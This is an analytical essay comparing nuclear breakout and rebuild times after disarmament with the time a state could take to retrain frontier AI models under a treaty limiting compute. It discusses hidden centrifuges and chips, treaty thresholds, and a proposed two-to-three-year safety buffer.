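Schell's defences have a similar drawback. They could protect a victim while it rebuilt, but a cheat that had them could also stop the small force the victim had just built. Harald Müller, a German specialist in arms control, suggested keeping each country's missile defences well below the combined missile strength that other countries could use against it, which works only if those countries would act together.

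Still, Ford did not reject the idea. He reasoned that because many countries already have some ability to build weapons, a version of this deterrence will exist whether or not anyone plans it, and a planned version might be the least bad choice. He also noted that the United States already used its factories as a hedge that allowed it to hold fewer warheads in reserve. At zero, though, he saw a circular problem, because rivals might accept the arrangement only after their relations had improved so much that they no longer needed it.

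### Hedging and expertise after disarmament

George Perkovich and James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted to find out how abolition could work. In a paper first published in 2008, they argue that some ability to rebuild would be inevitable, because the nuclear powers would still have their experts even if they destroyed their weapons complexes and put all their fissile material under inspection. Perkovich and Acton use "virtual arsenal" for a capacity to rebuild within weeks, and "surge capability" for a more passive one that would take months.

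Domestic politics would push governments to keep more than this minimum. Opposition parties could easily attack a leader who gave up the last weapons with no way to rebuild them. Perkovich and Acton do not think it was a coincidence that South Africa disarmed in secret. Once one nuclear power insisted on a hedge, the others would do the same or refuse to disarm.

They thought that a virtual arsenal might deter breakout and reassure allies who had relied on a nuclear power's protection, but they were less sure that a capability with a longer lead time would reassure those allies. Much like Schelling, they worried that in a crisis a government might begin rebuilding merely to show resolve, and provoke its rival into a race. Michael Quinlan, a British defence expert, concluded that the world would be more stable in the long term if a few states kept modest arsenals than if they had only virtual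 ones. Many countries without nuclear weapons would also resent an arrangement that left the old powers within weeks of a bomb. Perkovich and Acton suggest that these countries might tolerate it for a limited period, as a further step in disarmament.

Governments would need to manage expertise in any case. They could monitor what former weapon designers publish, make it an international crime to help a state build nuclear weapons, and oblige citizens to report violations. Closer surveillance would conflict with privacy, and Perkovich and Acton had no ready solution for machinists and other workers who know how to make the parts but publish nothing.

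They expected much of this problem to disappear over time, since they accepted MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that unwritten skills die with the people who have them. Nuclear powers could speed this up by stopping recruitment some years before disarmament and keeping only enough staff to look after the remaining weapons. Once the last people with these skills had died, the former nuclear powers would find it as hard to build a bomb as anyone else.

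This would lengthen everyone's rebuilding time and remove the old powers' head start. The added warning would be valuable, but countries differ in their industry and would not all lose expertise at the same rate. If rebuilding times grew longer without becoming more equal, the result would be closer to the fourth row of the table than to the second. Perkovich and Acton also discuss limits on civilian nuclear industry, which could change rebuilding times much sooner than waiting for a generation to die would.

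### Is the danger at zero or on the way there?

The 2009 volume includes 17 replies to Perkovich and Acton's paper, and some respondents disagreed with Schelling's premise. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, wrote that rebuilding an arsenal would take a long time and that the penalties for being caught would be severe. He therefore worried less about zero than about the stages just before it, when rivals have only a few weapons each, a small numerical advantage starts to matter, and a disarming first strike may look possible. But Freedman did not say how long rebuilding would take, and a long delay helps only if others notice the rebuilding in time to impose the penalties.

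Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, thought the paper paid too much attention to the hidden bomb and too little to a state that openly brandished its weapons. He asked whether conventional forces could defeat such a state quickly enough to save the millions who might die in a longer war. This situation corresponds to the period of A's monopoly in the race, when a response is most urgent and most dangerous. Roberts also expected the problem to arise long before zero, because as their arsenals shrank, the United States and Russia would each worry more about how fast the other could rebuild.

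Frank Miller, who had worked on American nuclear policy for decades, thought that nuclear weapons had kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945, and asked what would replace them. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar was less worried about breakout. In a passage Ford quotes, Zaluar predicted that if one state broke out, others would probably do the same and restore deterrence, which is Schell's mechanism. He expected this to work because every advanced industrial country would keep at least a theoretical ability to build a bomb.

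Müller thought virtual arsenals should be a temporary stage at most. If they became permanent, he argued, they would sustain the belief that nuclear war was possible at any time, along with institutions with an interest in preventing full abolition. He also argued that nobody could plan the final stage of disarmament in advance, because each step would change relations between the powers. To keep those relations peaceful, he proposed an arrangement like the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their rivalries after the Napoleonic wars.

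Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?*, their closing essay for the volume, say that this model deserves much more attention, partly because it involves no world government. They also recommend discussing Zaluar's proposal to reduce the global total to a few hundred weapons first. Zaluar thought this would bring many of the benefits of abolition with none of its alleged dangers. It would ease the problem of the race, since other states would already have weapons when a cheat built its first few.

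Perkovich returned to the subject in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida 2025), which argues that to prevent nuclear war, governments must focus more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons, and that many people in nuclear policy debates do the opposite. The 2008 paper also made political settlements a condition of abolition, but it examined the mechanics of verification and hedging in detail. If the later emphasis on politics is right, adjusting rebuilding times would achieve little between governments that expected to fight each other, as they do at the start of Schelling's race.

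### Where the durations came from

Few of the participants in this debate gave a figure, and none of the figures came from a calculation like those for Iran.

| Source | Time to rebuild | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | A few weeks or less | India, number of weapons not given | Guess, depending on readiness |
| Schell | A matter of weeks | First weapons from standby factories | A feature of the proposal |
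| RAND researchers, in Ford | Months | Hundreds to 2,000 weapons | A planning goal |
| Mazarr, in Ford | Days or weeks | A few dozen weapons stored in pieces | A feature of the proposal |
| Perkovich and Acton | At least several months | Weapons under a passive hedge | Assumption |
| Freedman | "Long" | An arsenal | No figure given |
| Bollfrass | None | – | – |

Three of these estimates describe what a treaty might allow. Schell's figure of weeks follows from his proposal that disarmed states keep enough plants and material to rebuild that quickly. Critics who quote "weeks" as a fact about any disarmed world treat one possible set of treaty terms as unavoidable.

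The technical evidence supports rebuilding times from a few weeks to several years, depending on what a state has kept. Schelling's figure of a few weeks for India and Freedman's description of the time as "long" could both be right if they apply to states that had given up different things.

Perkovich and Acton asked the nuclear powers to have their weapons establishments model which rebuilding capacities they could tolerate in one another. Two years later, Ford found almost no sign that anyone had worked out how many weapons a disarmed state would want to rebuild, or what kind. Without those estimates, nobody could draw up the schedule Schelling had asked for, which plots weapons against time. A breakout time gives only the first point on that curve, and a rearmament race would depend mostly on the later points.

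## How limits on civilian nuclear industry would change the estimate

Schell wanted disarmed states to keep enough plants and material to rebuild within weeks. A treaty could instead lengthen rebuilding times by limiting civilian nuclear industry. These limits would mostly increase M, the time to obtain fissile material, so they would delay a former nuclear power with finished non-nuclear parts more than a newcomer.

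The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives rough times for states that have kept different parts of the industry.

| What the state keeps | Quickest route | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing and separated plutonium | Make weapons from the plutonium | Weeks |
| A large national enrichment plant | Start making highly enriched uranium | Similarly short |
| Reactors, but no enrichment or reprocessing | Build a simple reprocessing plant and extract plutonium from spent fuel | 6–12 months |
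| Only spent fuel, after closing its reactors | The same | 6–12 months |
| Nothing | Build everything, as the United States did in 1942–45 | 3 years |

The first and last rows give the time to a finished weapon, and the others give only the time to obtain the material for one. Giving up separated plutonium and national fuel plants gains the most time for the least sacrifice, lengthening the estimate from weeks to at least six months. Closing the reactors as well adds no time as long as the state keeps its spent fuel, even in a deep repository.

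### Better inspections or a different industry

Perkovich and Acton divide the options once nuclear weapons are abolished into gradual improvements to IAEA inspections and radical changes to the industry. Inspectors could start tracking uranium soon after it leaves the mine, monitor neptunium-237, which could also fuel a weapon, visit more often, and look for smaller diversions. They could also search for signs of weaponisation, though they have little authority to do so where no nuclear material is involved.

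These measures would shorten the delay before detection, but they would not make M any longer. Perkovich and Acton doubt that such measures could ever create enough confidence for abolition. In their worst case, a state prepares everything else before it touches any inspected material. It might then need only days or even hours, since China made its first core in one day.

Governments have reacted far more slowly than that. Iran's secret enrichment programme came to light in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Perkovich and Acton expect faster action against an outright diversion in a world without nuclear weapons, but even a few days might be too long.

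Other governments may also dispute the evidence. Russia and China delayed action on Iran by asking for proof of its intentions. Inspectors may be unable to prove that a secret plant exists without visiting it, but the Security Council may refuse to demand a visit without proof. Perkovich and Acton suggest judging violations on the balance of probabilities and working more closely with national intelligence agencies. Except perhaps for the Manhattan Project's plants, Perkovich and Acton found no significant secret fuel plant that had operated without being suspected by a state with advanced intelligence. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the record would not include a plant that nobody ever suspected.

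### Removing the material

The physicist Frank von Hippel and three Princeton colleagues want to eliminate weapon-usable material. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues estimate that the world had about 1,845 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in 2014, enough for over 200,000 weapons if each used 15 kg of highly enriched uranium, 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 5 kg of reactor-grade plutonium. States commonly store the nuclear parts of dismantled warheads for possible reuse, according to *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*. In a review of the Princeton group's book, *Unmaking the Bomb*, Bunn (2015) writes that most states could make at least a crude device if they had the material.

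How much a smaller stock of enriched uranium adds to M depends on the enrichment plants that remain. Removing the stock would add well over a year to the time Iran Watch's small secret plant needs for five weapons. For the hypothetical commercial plant, removing the reactor fuel would add only about six and a half hours to the ideal time for one weapon.

Disposal is also slow, at least for plutonium. Russia and the United States have diluted more than 650 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. In 2000 they each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, but Feiveson and colleagues report little progress. The American plan to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel became too expensive. Feiveson and colleagues suggest mixing plutonium into radioactive waste when the waste is set in glass, or burying the plutonium in boreholes three to five kilometres deep.

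Lower enrichment limits would mainly affect submarine and research reactors. Inspection agreements let a state withdraw naval fuel from IAEA safeguards, which Perkovich and Acton consider a potentially serious loophole in a world without nuclear weapons. According to Feiveson and colleagues, the largest illicit diversion so far may have been several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that went from an American naval fuel plant to Israel in the 1960s.

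France already runs its naval reactors on low-enriched uranium. Such reactors are larger and noisier, and British and American submarines that switched to them would probably no longer have cores that last as long as the vessel. A 20 percent limit would also add little time if the state had an enrichment plant. Producing one significant quantity from uranium just below the limit takes about 500 SWU, or 13 days at the small secret plant and about an hour at the commercial one, not counting any time needed to rearrange the plant.

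Ending plutonium separation would add more time to the estimate. Perkovich and Acton consider matching plutonium production to fuel demand, which would shrink stockpiles but leave states with plants they could use to make plutonium for weapons after leaving the treaty. Feiveson and colleagues favour using uranium fuel once and then storing it, as most countries with nuclear power already do, so that no weapon-usable material is easily accessible. A state that wanted plutonium would first have to build a reprocessing plant.

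Countries that supply fuel could close even that route for their customers by taking the spent fuel back. Perkovich and Acton add that customers would then have less reason to want reprocessing, since they would no longer have to dispose of the waste. But the likely suppliers include the United States, France and Britain, so these three former nuclear powers would gain their customers' spent fuel as a source of plutonium.

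The Princeton group's most ambitious proposal is to ban the production and use of weapon-usable material for any purpose. The ban would lengthen M. It would also help with detection, because making the material would itself be a violation and other governments would no longer have to prove what a state meant to do with it. Reactors would still need low-enriched uranium, however, and the plants that make it could also make weapons-grade uranium.

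### Sharing the enrichment plants

Several states could own these plants jointly, or an international body could own them all. Perkovich and Acton ask whether India would dismantle its last warhead while Pakistan still controlled its enrichment complex, the Khan Research Laboratories, even under inspection. They treat shared ownership as a serious step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and cite Urenco and Eurodif as existing multinational enrichment companies. But they found that almost every state and company that produced fissile material opposed it.

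The host government could still send in troops to seize a jointly owned enrichment plant. The centrifuges would be the same, so M would still be several days to several weeks after a seizure. Perkovich and Acton argue that shared ownership might not prevent a seizure, but could make it more embarrassing and increase the penalties. Foreign staff would also raise the alarm at once, so other governments would have nearly the whole breakout time to respond.

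Putting the plants only in trustworthy countries would reduce the risk, but governments would be unlikely to agree on which countries to trust. Fairness would probably require plants in several regions.

Shared plants can also spread knowledge. Khan stole enrichment designs while working for one of Urenco's contractors. The owners could divide the work so that no single country's staff understood the whole process between them, which might also slow a host government trying to rearrange a plant it had seized. But some senior managers would still need to know how everything worked.

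### Starting from zero centrifuges

Closing national enrichment plants should lengthen M more than sharing them would, since a state would have to install new machines before it could enrich anything. *Coming Up Short* gives a rough calculation for Iran, made in 2026 during talks about banning enrichment and removing Iran's enriched uranium. It was published by Strategic Simplicity, a newsletter by specialists, many of whom once worked together in the US government.

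In the calculation, Iran enriches natural uranium until it has 1,000 kg at 3.67 percent, then uses all of it to make 25 kg at 90 percent. The first step takes 4.7 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, or 4,700 SWU if Iran starts with no enriched uranium. The second takes another 1,000 SWU. Meanwhile, Iran installs more cascades, which are linked groups of about 170 centrifuges.

| Starting point | New cascades a month | Time to material for one weapon |
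|---|---|---|
| Limits of the 2015 deal, old centrifuges | 2 | 9 months, or closer to 12 with rearrangement |
| The same limits, modern centrifuges | 6 | 4–5 months |
| No centrifuges and no enriched uranium | 6 | 6–7 months |

Removing everything adds only about two months to the middle case because the new machines soon provide far more capacity than Iran started with. If a state adds capacity at a steady rate r, the work it has completed after time t is rt²/2. The time needed for an amount of work S is therefore

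t = √(2S / r)

Each month, six new cascades of 170 machines, with each machine producing 6 SWU a year, add about 510 SWU to monthly capacity. Producing 5,700 SWU then takes 4.7 months. Strategic Simplicity gives a longer total partly because it counts new machines only from the month after installation and allows up to two months for the final step.

Slowing installation gains relatively little time because of the square root. At one cascade a month, a sixth of the rate, t is still slightly less than a year. Restricting the type of centrifuge also helps by reducing r. By June 2025, Iran's best machines were roughly six times as efficient as those it had in 2015, according to *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), reposted by QOSHE from *Foreign Affairs*.

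The calculation depends on Iran having replacement centrifuges ready. Installing six cascades a month for five months takes about 5,100 of them. Iran kept up that rate in 2025, but it may have been using a stockpile, and air strikes have since damaged its factories. If it had only the 1,300 or so spare centrifuges that Iran Watch thought possible, the same work would take more than nine months. Strategic Simplicity acknowledges that nobody outside Iran knows how many it has.

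The estimate of six to seven months therefore applies to a country with a large hidden store of equipment. A country without one would first have to make centrifuges, and might need much longer. To rely on the longer time, inspectors would have to confirm that the enrichment halls were empty, account for every centrifuge, and check the factories and materials that could produce more. The *Foreign Affairs* article likewise argues that limits on enrichment and stocks are not enough without new inspection procedures.

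Hidden equipment would matter even more in a former nuclear power with a commercial industry. If such a state closed the hypothetical 5-million-SWU plant but hid 1 percent of its centrifuges, it would retain a capacity of 50,000 SWU a year. Once installed, the hidden centrifuges could enrich enough natural uranium for a first weapon in about five weeks. Fetter and Oelrich worried that a state could cheat by hiding 1 percent of its fissile material, and hiding 1 percent of its centrifuges would be nearly as useful.

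Such machines could also be hard to find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* argues that Iran would now do better with many small surface workshops than with another plant under a mountain. The machines would still need uranium, about 8.5 tonnes of it in natural form in the calculation for Iran, so tracking uranium from the mine could expose a secret plant. But Ian Hore-Lacy of the World Nuclear Association, replying to Perkovich and Acton, notes that one weapon needs as little as five tonnes, which a country could extract from granite or seawater if it did not mind the cost.

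A full phase-out of nuclear power would remove the civilian excuse for making fuel. If the spent fuel also left the country, the state would have to build a new source of fissile material, as the United States did in the Second World War. The American programme employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. A former nuclear power with modern centrifuge designs could probably build one faster and with far fewer people, and any centrifuges it had hidden would shorten the time further.

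### Energy, fairness and vigilance

Hore-Lacy objects that climate change may be humanity's greatest danger, and that nuclear power is the only large low-carbon source ready to supply electricity continuously. This is a strong argument against phasing out reactors, but a weaker one against ending plutonium separation. Doyle (2015) points out in *The Material World of Nuclear Weapons* that civilian nuclear energy needs no weapon-usable material. Attempts to commercialise breeder reactors, the original reason for civilian reprocessing, have largely failed, despite spending that Feiveson and colleagues put at more than $100 billion.

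Perkovich and Acton are less certain about the distant future. If nuclear power grows enormously and uranium runs short, banning reprocessing could increase the use of fossil fuels. They also cite researchers who expect uranium from seawater to remain cheaper than reprocessing. Hore-Lacy recommends a newer kind of reprocessing that does not yield pure plutonium. Perkovich and Acton reply that this could make reprocessing seem normal and give a state that wanted the older kind an excuse to build a plant for it.

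Unequal treatment is a harder problem. Hore-Lacy asks how enrichment plants in Australia or Canada would make proliferation more likely. Perkovich and Acton answer that governments can change their minds about weapons, and that approving plants in those countries would make it harder to refuse them to South Korea, Taiwan or Egypt. They conclude that countries without nuclear weapons are unlikely to accept new limits unless the same rules apply to everyone.

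The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar warns that even proposing such limits could backfire, because countries close to having their own plants might hurry to build them while they still could. He would rather offer fuel on the open market and let most countries decide that buying it is cheaper. That might reduce the number of new plants, but it would leave existing ones running. Sagan sees a legal basis for going further. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and he argues that for countries without nuclear weapons this includes negotiating over control of fuel production.

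Demanding overly strict limits can also prevent an agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*, the American demand that Iran stop all enrichment seems to have contributed to the rejection of a 2005 Iranian offer that included a cap of 164 centrifuges, or one cascade. By May 2025 Iran had installed 125 cascades.

Longer breakout times might also make governments less watchful, which could cancel the improved odds of detection. Suppose again that inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret programme. A six-month programme then has a 53 percent chance of staying hidden until it finishes. If a treaty doubles the time needed to a year, but governments relax and the monthly chance of discovery falls to 5 percent, the programme has a 54 percent chance of staying hidden.

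A treaty could prevent some of this by fixing the inspection schedule and budget in advance, based on how fast a state could move with hidden equipment. It would be harder to make governments act on what inspectors found. Patricia Lewis, a verification specialist who also replied to Perkovich and Acton, agrees with them that automatic penalties would not work in practice. In an open breakout, though, the extra months could give a slow Security Council time to act.

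## Calculating the time to rebuild frontier AI training

A treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would raise much the same question as one abolishing nuclear weapons: how soon could a state that broke it regain what it had given up? Large AI models depend on specialised chips much as enriched uranium depends on centrifuges, and analysts can estimate training time with a similar division. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses the nuclear term "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction.

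### Where an AI clock would start and stop

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 carry out the operations, and analysts express the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents. Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year.

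Training compute therefore corresponds to separative work, and chips to centrifuges. The weights have no good nuclear counterpart, because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so they would be even easier to hide than the plutonium in Schelling's freezing compartment.

An AI breakout time needs a starting point and an end point, as a nuclear one does. At the start, the chips might be switched off under inspection, dispersed in small clusters, or destroyed. The best models might be deleted, or frozen so that people can use them but not develop them further. The end point could be when the violator has reproduced a past frontier model, or when it has reached a specified dangerous capability. Reproduction is much easier to estimate, because outsiders know roughly how much compute the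 original model took, while nobody knows how much a new capability will need.

### The time for one training run

Once the chips are running, the calculation is

time = training compute / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves in practice. In mid-2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 of them would take

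5 × 10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds

or about 1,980 years. A cluster of 100,000 would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The largest run with a published figure now appears to be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or about 10^27. That doubles both times, to nearly 4,000 years and 231 days. OpenAI, however, trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them could do the run in about three months. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online. If those are equally fast, they could repeat the run in a little over three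 weeks.

Developers can also make very capable models with much less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, and for proposals such as Plan A, which would publish new algorithms and watch the large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more. He guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of them, and thought newer methods might reproduce it with 10^26. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, had speculated that an earlier model in the same family took about 10^27. Outsiders who estimate a recent model's training compute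 for the formula may therefore be off by a factor of several.

The table shows how long each of these amounts would take on H100 clusters of different sizes, and how hard Scher and colleagues think the clusters would be to find.

| H100s | Finding the cluster | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 23 days | 116 days | 231 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 231 days | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
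| 1,000 | Unclear | 6.3 years | 32 years | 63 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 63 years | 317 years | 634 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 396 years | 1,980 years | 3,960 years |

With present algorithms, a cluster small enough to hide would be far too slow to matter. Centrifuges are harder for inspectors, because a plant as small as the hypothetical one in Iran Watch's estimates could enrich uranium fast enough to matter. The most worrying entry in the table is 10,000 chips and 10^26 FLOP. A violator with that many chips would need less than eight months to complete the training run, and intelligence agencies would have to find a site a tenth the size of the one that trained Astra.

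These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues assume training uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast, and this would halve every figure. They describe 50 percent utilisation as realistic but optimistic. Berg and Ho of Epoch AI assume 40 percent, which would lengthen each time by a quarter.

### Restoring the inputs

As with enrichment, the total time includes a delay D before the main work, here training, can start. If a state can restore its data centres, power supply, chips and staff at the same time, D is however long the slowest of the four takes.

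When the chips survive in working data centres, D might be only days, and the training run takes up most of the total time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs each month. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about five weeks.

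A treaty that closed only the leading companies' clusters would leave many chips untouched. At the end of 2025, the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A government could also seize chips from private companies. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that pooling American chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would shorten its training time by the same factor.

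Hidden chips raise the same problem as hidden uranium. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s were sold worldwide through 2025. If 1 percent were missing from the inventory, as Fetter and Oelrich feared for fissile material, and those chips were put in one data centre, they could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 57 days.

Some states could rebuild faster than others. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than fourteen months. This gap is much bigger than the 20 percent in the example of the race to rearm.

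#### Data centres and power

If a state has chips but no data centre, construction probably takes longest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest completed frontier data centre and twelve months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. Berg and Ho give slightly more than four months for the first Colossus site and say that 16 months would normally count as very impressive for a similar project. Adding the 116-day training run to 4 to 16 months of construction gives about 8 to 20 months. These times are for builders who already have contractors, equipment and suppliers, and a state under sanctions might take longer.

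Power would limit a state that wanted to go far beyond past models more than one that wanted to reproduce them. Plants above 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build, but 100,000 H100 chips need only about 140 megawatts, which a government could take from existing power stations. That figure uses Berg and Ho's estimates of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and another 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. Their own scenario was a project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which would need 7.4 gigawatts even with more efficient chips. They thought an American government could still supply this by giving the project priority for gas plants that companies already planned to build, or by requisitioning power nearby.

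#### Chips

Destroying the chips may gain little time if the factories keep running. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need less than five days to replace 100,000 of them. The new chips would be ready long before the building to house them.

A cap on chip production would slow rebuilding, but less than proportionally. If chips arrive at a steady rate and start work at once, the amount of training completed grows with the square of the time, as enrichment did when Iran installed centrifuges month by month. The Grok 4 training run needs about 380,000 chip-months. Chips arriving at Broadcom's recent rate would complete it in roughly one month. If production were cut by more than 98 percent, to 10,000 chips a month, the run would still take less than nine months. Scher and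 colleagues include production limits in their draft to stop a country from building up capacity before it withdraws.

If the factories are gone too, chip production becomes the slowest step by far. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. They don't show how they reached this figure, but the supply chain makes it plausible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of those chips, and two or three firms make most of the high-speed memory. A state would have to reproduce this whole supply chain, and a rival could watch or attack any part of it.

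| What survives | Slowest step | Rough total for the Grok 4 run on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and enough chips to run the model | Starting the model | Perhaps days |
| Data centres and their chips | Training | 4 months |
| Chips, but no data centre | Construction | 8–20 months |
| Factories, but no chips or data centre | Construction | 8–20 months |
| No chips or factories | Chip production | A decade or more |

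#### Staff and weights

The table assumes that the state still has people who know how to train large models. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so if a state had lost its specialists, replacing them might cause the longest delay. The skills could also fade during a long halt, as bomb-making skills do, though nobody has tested how fast.

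Reproducing a known model should be quicker than developing a new one. Developers spend large amounts of compute on experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for training itself, but probably more when experiments are included. A team with the old code, data and records could skip most of these experiments. In this respect, a former frontier developer resembles a former nuclear power with a tested warhead design. Berg and Ho warn that a project making a big jump in scale would have to do trial runs one after another, and adding chips would do little to shorten them.

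If a copy of the weights survives, the state does not have to repeat the training. It needs only enough chips to run the model, which can be very few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, although such a small cluster could serve few users or AI agents at once. Deleting weights therefore adds to the rebuilding time only if every copy is deleted, which inspectors would find much harder to confirm than the closure of a data centre.

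### Treaty limits and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring and approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty. Parties would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored facility.

The cluster limit matches the training limits fairly well. With 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so a hobbyist could do small runs without permission, but a secret run at the prohibited level would be impractically slow. The limit on further training is much easier to break, because a cluster of 16 H100s, too small for anyone to monitor, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

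The draft gives parties 120 days to declare and consolidate their clusters, and a 100,000-chip cluster could complete the Grok 4 run in 116 days. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, so such a run would probably not stay secret. However, other governments would have to stop it before they had a full inventory.

The thresholds are far below today's frontier, and training Astra took about a thousand times the maximum compute they permit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce dangerous capabilities, and because a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Based on past trends, they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

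At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster that now needs 116 days to match Grok 4 would need 39 days after a year and 13 after two. The change is more dramatic for a small cluster, because its owner can wait for better algorithms and then start. If the owner waits t years, the total time on 16 H100s is

t + 1,980 / 3^t years

A cluster that started training today would take nearly two thousand years to finish. Its owner would finish soonest by waiting seven years and then training for eleven months, a total of less than eight years. The same trend would let a 10^24 FLOP run match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models after just over four years, without breaching the threshold.

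This is why the draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial provision. If the restrictions cut the improvement to 10 percent a year, the shortest total for the 16-chip cluster would be about 65 years. Estimates this long depend almost entirely on the assumed rate of progress, so they could be far off if that rate is wrong. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. A comparable discovery would bring nearly two years of expected progress at once, perhaps with little warning. But the threefold trend comes from a period when companies could experiment freely on larger and larger clusters, so progress might slow under a treaty even if some researchers ignored the ban.

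The treaty's limit is meant to keep models well below Grok 4's level, so a cap of 16 chips can be justified even though 64 chips with algorithms ten times as efficient would still need about 50 years for the Grok 4 run. That tenfold gain would also take only slightly over two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

Delaying a treaty also shortens the rebuild time because computing capacity keeps growing. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. Together with improvements in algorithms, this growth cuts the time the largest site needs to reproduce a given model about tenfold a year.

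The notice a state must give before leaving the treaty also depends on these estimates. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft requires twelve months, during which the other parties may make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months for when a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to catch up and has begun building a data centre. The fastest data centre took four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of that country. But a short notice period also helps any member that wants to break out, because a member with working data centres could train a Grok 4-scale model within four months of withdrawing, or less if it had more chips.

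### A two-to-three-year target

In September 2026, a writer proposed online that governments choose a minimum breakout time and set compute limits to achieve it, rather than follow the usual order of choosing a limit and then asking how long a breakout would take. The proposal is modeled on the Iran deal, which aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. The writer wants at least two to three years between the best permitted AI and gravely dangerous AI, meaning a system that can either improve itself without human help or assist someone in carrying out a biological attack.

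The central argument is that a pause may be unsafe even if the permitted models are harmless in themselves, because current models help researchers build their successors. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than the fifth before it, so a pause at 80 percent of the way might leave other governments too little time to catch a violator. Uranium is different because a stock of enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges run faster.

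The writer chose two to three years because they wanted at least one in practice, so that slow institutions have time to react. AI progress is hard to predict, and the writer would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The writer thought that, at the pace of September 2026, fully autonomous self-improvement was one to two years away. A pause at the existing frontier would therefore give too little time, and the writer's instinct was to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models.

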